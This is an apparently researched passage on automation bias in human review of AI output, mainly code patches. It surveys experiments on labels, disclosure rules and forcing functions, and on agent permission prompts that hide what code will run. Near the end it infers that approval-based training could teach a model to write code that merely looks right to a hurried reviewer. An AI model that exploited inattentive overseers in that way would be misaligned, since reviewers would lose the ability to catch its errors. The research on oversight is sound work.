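Facebook introduced Getafix at about the same time and presented it openly as a tool. Getafix learned patterns from Facebook engineers' past fixes and used them to suggest repairs for common mistakes, such as using a value that might be empty. In a 2019 paper, Bader, Scott and colleagues tested it on six kinds of bug, and its first suggestion exactly matched the human fix in 12% to 91% of cases, depending on the kind. An exact match is a strict standard, because a different patch can also be correct. Still, with a range this wide, reviewers can learn little about an individual patch from the name of the tool that wrote it, even if the tool has a good record overall. An engineer who had learned to trust Getafix on one kind of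 bug could easily trust it too much on another.

### Tools presented as security specialists

The AIDev figures provide little evidence about specialist labels, since all five agents are general-purpose coding tools. Security is also a small part of their work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among the 33,596 in the popular projects, or just under 4%.

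Qi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Alfadel and colleagues in which projects declined a third of the security updates from Dependabot, a GitHub bot that proposes upgrades to outside libraries. So maintainers do not always accept an update, even when they know it is meant to improve security. But the study does not show how many of the same updates they would have accepted from an ordinary contributor, and upgrading a library is a much narrower task than writing a new fix.

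Most published figures on newer tools come from the companies that make the tools. Google DeepMind itself counted the 72 accepted fixes from its tool CodeMender, and The Hacker News (2025) repeated the figure. Calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of patches that projects refused or had not yet reviewed. Because researchers at Google DeepMind (2025) checked every patch first, even a high rate would reflect their selection as well as the tool's ability. Maintainers may also have responded to Google's name or to the researchers' willingness to answer questions.

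In 2024, GitHub reported that developers took a median of 28 minutes to resolve an alert with a Copilot Autofix suggestion, compared with about an hour and a half by hand. The suggestions may have been good and saved a lot of work, or developers may have accepted them after only a brief look. Developers may also have used Autofix more often for simple flaws. To tell these explanations apart, GitHub would need to report how many accepted fixes later proved incomplete.

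Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source software since 2016, and the company's *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) presents automated patches as a way to reduce the resulting burden on maintainers. A maintainer with dozens of unfixed vulnerabilities has good reason to welcome a patch from a security tool but little time to check it for mistakes.

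### Rules on disclosing AI use

A reviewer can respond to an origin label only if the patch has one. Some projects now require contributors to disclose AI use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Hora and Robbes, reports that 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub had AI policies. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required disclosure, so only about 60 of the 1,000 projects had a disclosure rule. In other projects, a reviewer may have to use the code, the description or the submitting account to guess whether a patch is AI-written.

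When disclosure is voluntary, contributors who expect a penalty may not mention the AI tool, while those who have checked the code carefully may be happy to. A comparison of labelled and unlabelled pull requests would then partly measure differences between contributors, and some of the code counted as human-written would be AI-written.

Evidence on the effect of disclosure rules is limited. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Chen and colleagues that found more disclosure and richer discussion during review in projects with explicit AI policies, along with differences in code quality. The rules may have caused the discussion by helping reviewers see where to ask questions, but projects with attentive reviewers may also be more likely to write such rules. More discussion also doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers catch more faults, because some of it may be about the disclosure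 itself.

Stricter handling of AI-written code could also hurt newcomers, who have no record in the project for reviewers to rely on. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also summarises work by Afroz and colleagues, who studied 294 projects as pressure from AI-generated contributions grew. They estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of those contributors may have submitted poor AI-written code, but others may have lost out because maintainers had become more cautious with everyone they did not know.

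Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues wanted more than a statement that AI was involved. For AI-written pull requests, 35.6% chose a summary of which parts were generated and which a person had edited as one of the most useful things to receive in advance, compared with 11.7% for human-written ones. Similarly, 33.9% chose a statement by the contributor that they could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for human-written pull requests. The name of a future maintainer was about equally popular for both kinds (12.6% for AI-written and 13.8% for human-written). Reviewers apparently care less about who is named as maintainer than about whether the person submitting the patch understands it. A contributor who understood Patch A might have been able to explain why the final slash was missing, or might have noticed the mistake while trying to.

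## What keeps a label from replacing inspection

Developers worry about relying too much on AI but have few remedies. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers feared that AI assistance would make their reviews shallower. They had useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, such as imprecise comments, but not for this one. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly outside programming, and each acts on a different step of the decision. None of the experiments described here was designed to test whether a remedy counters the effect of labelling a patch as a specialised tool's work.

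### Judging the patch before seeing the label

A reviewer could read the code and record a verdict before learning which tool wrote it. The label then can't affect how the reviewer reads the code, although it can still affect the final decision.

Participants in the Amsterdam experiment made their first choices before the label was announced, yet the group given the true label still changed about a fifth of its choices afterwards. An early verdict therefore doesn't remove the label's influence. The experiment had no group that saw the label first, so it can't show whether an early verdict reduces that influence.

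*Who Goes First?* (2022) compares radiologists who saw an AI system's flags immediately with others who recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Both groups looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of animals. The table shows their accuracy on the findings that experts rarely disagree about.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's flags immediately | 96% | 62% |
| Diagnosed first | 94% | 66% |

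These differences are small and imprecise. If they are real, diagnosing first raises accuracy by 4 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the advice is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than a third of the advice is wrong. In the AI Cyber Challenge test, 38% of Claude Code's plausible patches were wrong, just above that threshold. The case for diagnosing first is stronger if merging a wrong patch does more harm than refusing a correct one.

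Radiologists who diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's assessment took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But they made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, which was 5% of the judgments that disagreed with the AI.

Other people are more easily swayed by a wrong AI answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged three fictitious criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system gave the wrong verdict on the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. When the first group then saw the wrong verdict and could revise their answers, the share who were right fell to 43%.

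Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's wrong answer, while 32 ended with the right answer and 32 with "medium probability of guilt". The wrong advice mainly made people unsure. An unsure code reviewer can ask for changes or consult a colleague.

People who make a judgment before seeing an AI's advice can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that outperformed doctors using conventional resources. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the first group scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was not significant.

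The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system, and the researchers saw signs that these answers influenced its analysis, which was meant to be independent. A repair tool that receives the reviewer's verdict before explaining its patch could also repeat the reviewer's mistake.

Some evidence suggests that code reviewers inspect less widely when they see a tool's output first. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code either unaided or starting from an automated review. When they started from the automated review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised, but concentrated on the places it pointed to and saved no time. Developers may still prefer to see the tool's output first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at a Swedish company in which developers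 generally preferred AI-led reviews to asking the AI for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

### A success rate in place of a speciality

From the label "security tool", a reviewer can only guess how often the tool is right. The label could instead read "correct in 14 of 40 earlier path traversal fixes". That figure would inform the reviewer's expectation before reading the patch, which is the prior in Bayes' rule. Exact figures like this may be one reason the students in Skitka's written exercises weighed the computer's advice sensibly.

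An overall accuracy rate can still mislead. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. They put its accuracy at roughly two thirds, but only 18% of the people it classified as high-risk reoffended. An official who knew only the overall figure would trust a high-risk classification far too much.

Suppose a tool's patches are correct for 90% of missing checks for empty values and 30% of path traversal flaws. Three quarters of its patches are for missing checks and the rest are for path traversal, so its overall success rate is 75%. A reviewer who accepts any patch with at least a 70% chance of being correct would accept the path traversal patches based on that overall rate, although most of them are wrong.

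Success rates for narrower categories of patch are more relevant but rest on fewer cases. Four of the ten SeqTrans patches that passed the tests were correct, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 17% to 69%. Splitting those ten by type of flaw would leave very few cases in each group. Giving the counts as well as the percentage would at least let reviewers see how little evidence there is.

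The label also has to specify what the rate measures. SeqTrans's developers could truthfully report that 40% of its plausible patches were correct, or that it correctly fixed 5% of the 79 flaws in the collection. A reviewer deciding whether to merge a patch needs the first figure, preferably measured on flaws that were not in the tool's training data. Even a good figure describes only earlier patches, so a reviewer who notices that Patch A lets requests into a neighbouring folder should reject it whatever the tool's record.

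### Accountability and practice with errors

Accountability is meant to make people check more carefully because they will have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had less success with professional pilots, whose performance did not improve significantly when the researchers imposed accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Imposing accountability may also have added little because professional pilots already felt responsible. A maintainer who will have to repair the code if it breaks may feel responsible already too.

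What a team holds reviewers accountable for also matters. If it rewards them for closing security alerts quickly, they have a reason to check less. If it blames them for merging bad patches but never for refusing good ones, they have a reason to refuse more patches, both good and bad.

Training can change how often people expect a tool to fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. Some saw the system miss faults during training, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who saw the misses made fewer omission errors but not fewer commission errors.

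With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on commission errors. But the result suggests that people learn to watch for the kind of failure they have experienced. A reviewer whose scanner has missed flaws might search the rest of the file more carefully but still merge Patch A. To prevent that, the training would probably need to include convincing but wrong patches.

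Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, concluding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Bahner and colleagues' results are compatible with that conclusion, since it is possible to reduce one type of error without preventing the bias.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a teaching platform that inserts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code for programming students to find and repair. The researchers studied how students responded to the bugs and what they thought of the exercise. To find out whether this practice makes students better reviewers, someone would have to test them later on code without the exercise's warnings and feedback.

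### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people between receiving advice and accepting it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

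| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Any of the three forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost by seeing its suggestion, but it did not significantly improve their results overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. In code review, the equivalent would be reviewers rejecting more correct patches.

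The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that making a choice first worked better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, success when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking, but the rise from 3% to 6% among the others was not significant.

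Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk that psychiatric patients will become violent. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

A pause alone gives the reviewer no new evidence. A reviewer who waits 30 seconds before deciding on Patch A, but doesn't think of neighbouring folders, will still merge it. Pausing 30 seconds before each of 40 patches would also take 20 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest measures only when they are likely to improve the decision, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends interrupting acceptance where over-reliance occurs.

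### What has worked in code review

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers what to look for. Braz and colleagues (2022) gave some of their 150 developers no special instructions, asked others to look for security flaws, and gave a third group both that request and a security checklist. The request made developers more likely to find a vulnerability, but adding the checklist did not significantly improve on that.

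Asking reviewers to consider security takes almost no effort, but anyone reviewing a security patch already knows that security is at stake. A more specific request, such as "find an input that still gets through", might help more. A specialist label also mentions security, but it could just as easily lead reviewers to assume that an expert has already dealt with it.

Warnings can direct attention to changes that need closer review. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues tested Gherald, a tool that shows how experienced a change's author is and how often the affected files and methods have had bugs. The 26 participants with Gherald found an average of 30% of the known defects in their assigned changes, compared with 12% for the 22 participants without it. The number of defects found per hour did not improve significantly.

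The gain in defects found was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.03) but would have narrowly missed the usual 5% level in a two-tailed test. The researchers counted only known defects, so the participants with Gherald may also have raised more false alarms that went uncounted.

Meta tested a stronger measure on a much larger scale. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a 2026 trial of 15,794 changes that a language model had rated among the riskiest 5%. Meta assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience to a random half of them. Authors who tried to merge a change without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one had to give a reason.

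Compared with the usual process, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes fell below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. The results are promising, but the trial did not measure whether fewer faults reached users. The same model was used to flag the changes and to assess whether they had become safer, so authors may partly have learned how to lower its risk scores. Some of the abandoned changes may also have been good ones.

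In a second trial, with 5,372 risky changes, Meta chose the additional reviewers with a new model that gave more weight to recent, relevant experience. These reviewers commented 9.9% more and approved 7.8% more changes than reviewers chosen with the old model, but the final risk scores did not change significantly. More approvals are not clearly an improvement if the aim is to catch mistakes.

Smaller changes should help reviewers read the code. Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Tao and colleagues that large changes combining several unrelated issues hindered review, and in Singh's experiment there was more over-compliance in complex code. Separating unrelated changes is therefore sensible, but splitting a single fix can make it harder to judge. If one function removes a slash that another relies on, two reviewers who each see only one of the functions may both approve.

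Independent tests can reject a wrong patch before anyone sees its label. Someone who knows the flaw but has not seen the patch could write one test that requests `../invoices-internal/list.txt`, which Patch A would fail, and another that requests `2025/17.txt`, which Patch B would fail. Writing such tests takes time, and a mistaken test can reject a correct patch. Tests also cannot replace the review, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the automated tests.

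### Hiding the origin or showing it

If reviewers don't know who or what wrote a patch, they can't give the name too much weight. Asking them to ignore the name is less reliable, because they may not notice its influence. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers looked at information besides the code more than they later reported.

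The argument for hiding labels is strongest for claims of competence, such as "principal engineer" or "security specialist". At Microsoft, Butler and colleagues found that job titles affected ratings, but detected no effect from disclosing AI use, so a project has less reason to hide that an AI model was involved.

Telling reviewers where code came from can improve their checking. It seems to have done so for the programmers who fixed more bugs when they knew that Copilot had written the code. Gherald's information about authors also seems to have helped, perhaps because it gave reviewers reasons for doubt as well as confidence.

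But people can respond to the same label in opposite ways. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of 32 participants changed what they looked for when code was labelled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and paid more attention to readability and coding conventions, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. The label could therefore help a sceptical reviewer find the mistake in Patch A and distract a trusting one from it.

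Projects also need a record of where patches came from to calculate a tool's success rate and to find its other patches after discovering a recurring mistake. Reviewers need to know whom to ask about the code. Removing a tool's name from the page may not hide its identity if reviewers can recognise the style of the patch.

How much information to show reviewers is an open question. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for research into which evidence improves the review of AI-written code, including records of the code's origin, how it was checked and the reasons behind it. The survey by Rahman and colleagues cannot settle this, because respondents may have been thinking of human-written and AI-written pull requests that differed in risk and quality as well as authorship.

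A project could record a patch's origin but show it, along with the tool's results on similar flaws, only after the reviewer has entered a first verdict. Before then, the reviewer could still see useful warnings that don't name the tool, such as "check what happens at the folder boundary". If the reviewer wanted to change a rejection to an acceptance after seeing this information, the project could require them to point to something in the code or tests that justified the change.

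This procedure would add a step to every review, and the radiologists' results suggest that some reviewers would ignore good information that arrived late. It would also suit projects badly if their rules treat AI-written code differently from the start. Other projects could test it by randomly choosing whether to show the tool's name early or late for each patch, then counting the wrong patches reviewers accept and the correct ones they reject.

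## Which findings carry over to people checking other AI outputs

People now check many AI outputs besides patches, including diagnoses, research summaries and the commands an agent proposes. Outside programming, the closest equivalent to the Amsterdam experiment is the "AI nurse" experiment, which measured ratings but not decisions. Whether a specialist label would change people's decisions in these other tasks therefore has to be inferred mostly from how similar they are to reviewing patches.

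### Four conditions for transfer

Most of the experiments on patches and automated aids share four conditions. The checker can see the output and some evidence about whether it is right, checking takes effort, errors are rare or subtle, and the source comes with a claim of competence. If people can see no evidence, a label can't make them less likely to examine it. If checking is effortless, they will probably check regardless of the label. If errors are frequent and obvious, people soon learn how far to trust a claim of competence.

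| Task | Evidence in view | Cost of checking | Errors | Claim of competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | The code and test results | Minutes to hours | Common in some tools, often subtle | The tool's name, sometimes a speciality |
| Medical recommendation | The scan or record, rarely the true answer | Minutes, or a further examination | Often subtle | Often a product built for that speciality |
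| Agent's request for approval | A command, often without its effects | Low for one request, high for hundreds | Harmful requests are probably rare | Usually a general agent's name |
| Long research answer | The text and its sources | Minutes for each claim | A few wrong claims among many right ones | Fluent text, citations, sometimes a "research" label |

Medical recommendations are the closest match to patches, and requests for approval are the furthest from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files. In 80 cases the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help, because it does not show that code, whereas a reviewer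 who merges Patch A has overlooked a fault that was on the screen.

Findings about workload and repetition apply better to approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. People can also still supervise agents while approving their actions automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often.

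People checking a long research answer may stop too early. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but participants treated a single source that agreed as enough. Similarly, a reviewer might run the three tests for the invoice website and merge Patch A when they pass.

### What is easier about checking code

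A reviewer can run a patch, whereas a doctor has no comparable way to try out a diagnosis. One well-chosen test, for example, shows that Patch A is faulty. A label should therefore have less influence on code review than on tasks without such tests, provided that reviewers write the tests.

A project can also reverse a patch, which reduces the harm from accepting a wrong one. But someone has to notice the fault first, and removing the patch does not secure private keys that an attacker has already copied.

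Several people may also review the same patch, although having a partner had no significant effect on errors in Skitka's flight experiment.

### What is new about AI advice

The monitor in Skitka's experiment gave short instructions and failed in two ways that the students knew about. A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Its failures are also more varied, so a reviewer who has seen it mishandle file paths has learned little about how it handles passwords.

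An AI tool's track record can also go out of date quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor releases new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours. At that rate, more than 30 versions could come out in a week, and a label such as "correct in 14 of 40 earlier fixes" might describe a mixture of models no longer in use.

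People also increasingly check work that they could not have done themselves. An experienced radiologist can read a mammogram unaided, but someone reviewing an AI-written analysis may not know how to produce one. They also can't ask a human author what the work was meant to do. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* make this complaint about AI-written code.

### Checking an AI with help from another AI

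An AI assistant can make checking easier, but people may also follow its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Online raters judged whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate, some with help from an AI "fact-verification assistant". The table shows the raters' accuracy on 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence. The assistant was right on about 60% of them.

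| What raters saw | Assistant was right | Assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |

Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts followed its mistakes. Those who saw only the evidence improved when the assistant was right and did no worse when it was wrong. A wrong verdict shown alone did not significantly reduce accuracy, although the result was close to the threshold for significance. The reasoning may therefore have contributed to the raters' errors, as the cited sources may have contributed to physicians' errors in Chanda and colleagues' study.

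The best kind of help also changed as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate overall.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of a specialised AI judge. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw scores and reasons from EduPanel, which combines three AI agents with different roles. The researchers had changed some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had warned participants that the assistant could be wrong, but had not told them about the planted errors.

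The participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. If every other response counts as acceptance, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 and their criterion about −0.7. This means they could tell good advice from bad moderately well but leaned towards accepting it, unlike the students in the Amsterdam experiment. Subtle errors were harder to catch even with a clear warning, as participants caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

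Participants rarely changed their own scores, perhaps because they had scored every video before seeing the AI's advice. Where the researchers had planted an error, participants revised 21% of their scores, and Dong and colleagues report that 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score. Using three specialised agents did not reduce the judge's average error, which was the same when a single model call did everything.

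Giving people more time does not guarantee better decisions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were right "most of the time", and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Participants answered 73% of questions correctly with the list and 74% without it. They would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer without doing any research. They became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

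The list gave people things to look up but no new evidence. It also came from the model whose answer they were checking, so it could easily have left out whatever that model had missed. A repair tool that lists the risks in its own patch would have the same weakness.

Another option is to have two AI models argue for opposite answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people's accuracy on questions about science and technology rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read such a debate. With a single AI adviser, which had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups seem to have had about 92 and 80 people, in which case the final gap of 9 points could easily be due to chance.

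*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser, in this case for assessing claims about COVID-19. But in Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters two opposing arguments had no clear effect on accuracy, whether the assistant was right or wrong. Debate seems to make people less likely to accept a persuasive mistake, but it may also deprive them of good advice.

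People can also reject too much good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with AI advice based on more than one kind of data. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The first figure is higher because most of the advice was correct. The published averages imply that participants overrode about 28% of correct advice and 39% of wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. More detailed displays made them follow correct advice more often but did not detectably help them reject wrong advice.

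Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar asymmetry on difficult questions from several fields. Seeing an AI model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but on average people were no less accurate with the wrong suggestions than they had been without help.

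The most favourable result comes from a tool for reviewing default judgments, which are court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the tool's wrong recommendations, and the gains from its correct recommendations outweighed the losses from the wrong ones they followed.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers who focused on the places an automated review flagged also found hardly any of the planted problems it had not listed.

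Some of these assistants had specialised roles, but none of the experiments compared the same assistant with and without a specialist label. The experiments show that people follow a specialised checker's mistakes, but not how much of this is due to its claimed speciality.

### When people's approvals train the model

Developers also use people's decisions to train AI models. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model that suggests code as a programmer types. In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

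```
0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p)
```

The expected reward is positive when p is above 0.25. Suppose users accept a certain kind of wrong suggestion 20% of the time, and a specialist label raises this to 30%. The expected reward rises from −0.05 to +0.05, so training would encourage the model to make a suggestion it would otherwise have learned to withhold.

None of the studies described here trained a model on approvals that a label had influenced, so it is an inference that a label could affect training in this way. The effect would depend on how the label worked. If it raised acceptance equally for all suggestions, the model would still learn which ones users preferred, but would make too many suggestions. If it made people read less carefully, the model could learn to write code that looks right at a glance.

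In Cursor's published results, the new version of its model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number accepted hardly changed. Most of the increase in the acceptance rate came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, so the results don't suggest that the model had simply become more persuasive. Acceptance rates alone can't show whether the accepted code was correct.

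Cursor also measures whether its coding agent's edits remain in the code. This is a stricter test than acceptance, but the incomplete fix in plexus-utils would have passed it for more than nine years.

There is direct evidence that AI suggestions can change the human judgments used to evaluate models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. The majority's labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when people worked without its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw them. GPT-4's score for agreement with the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had not changed.

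Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them, so the suggestions themselves seem to have mattered more than being told their source. The themes were open to interpretation, so some of the changes may have been improvements. Even so, a developer who used these labels to test GPT-4 would be measuring its influence on people as well as its ability.

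Replacing human raters with AI models would not remove the effect of labels. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's, another AI model, rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Marioriyad and colleagues in which AI judges ranked texts labelled as an expert's above those labelled as a human's, and texts labelled as a language model's below both.

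### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, to interpret it correctly, and to disregard or override it.

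These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law, dated to July 2026 by the law firm Cooley, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. A tool that repairs an ordinary company's website would not normally belong to either group.

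Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because they can still lack the time or knowledge to find a particular mistake. Participants in Dong and colleagues' study knew that the AI judge could be wrong and still let more than half of the planted errors pass.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies and concluded that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Hindi reports in *Green* (2025) that he has since added that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

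People's ability to oversee AI arguably depends on the task and the help they receive. The reviewers of default judgments caught most of their assistant's mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and people who saw only the AI's evidence judged the rest. Together, they judged 91.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Jain and colleagues also argue that people will have to remain involved because AI systems are meant to follow human values, which change over time.

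These replies answer the claim that human oversight can't work, but they don't justify assuming it will. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study had time, internet access and a warning, yet did no better than if they had accepted every answer.
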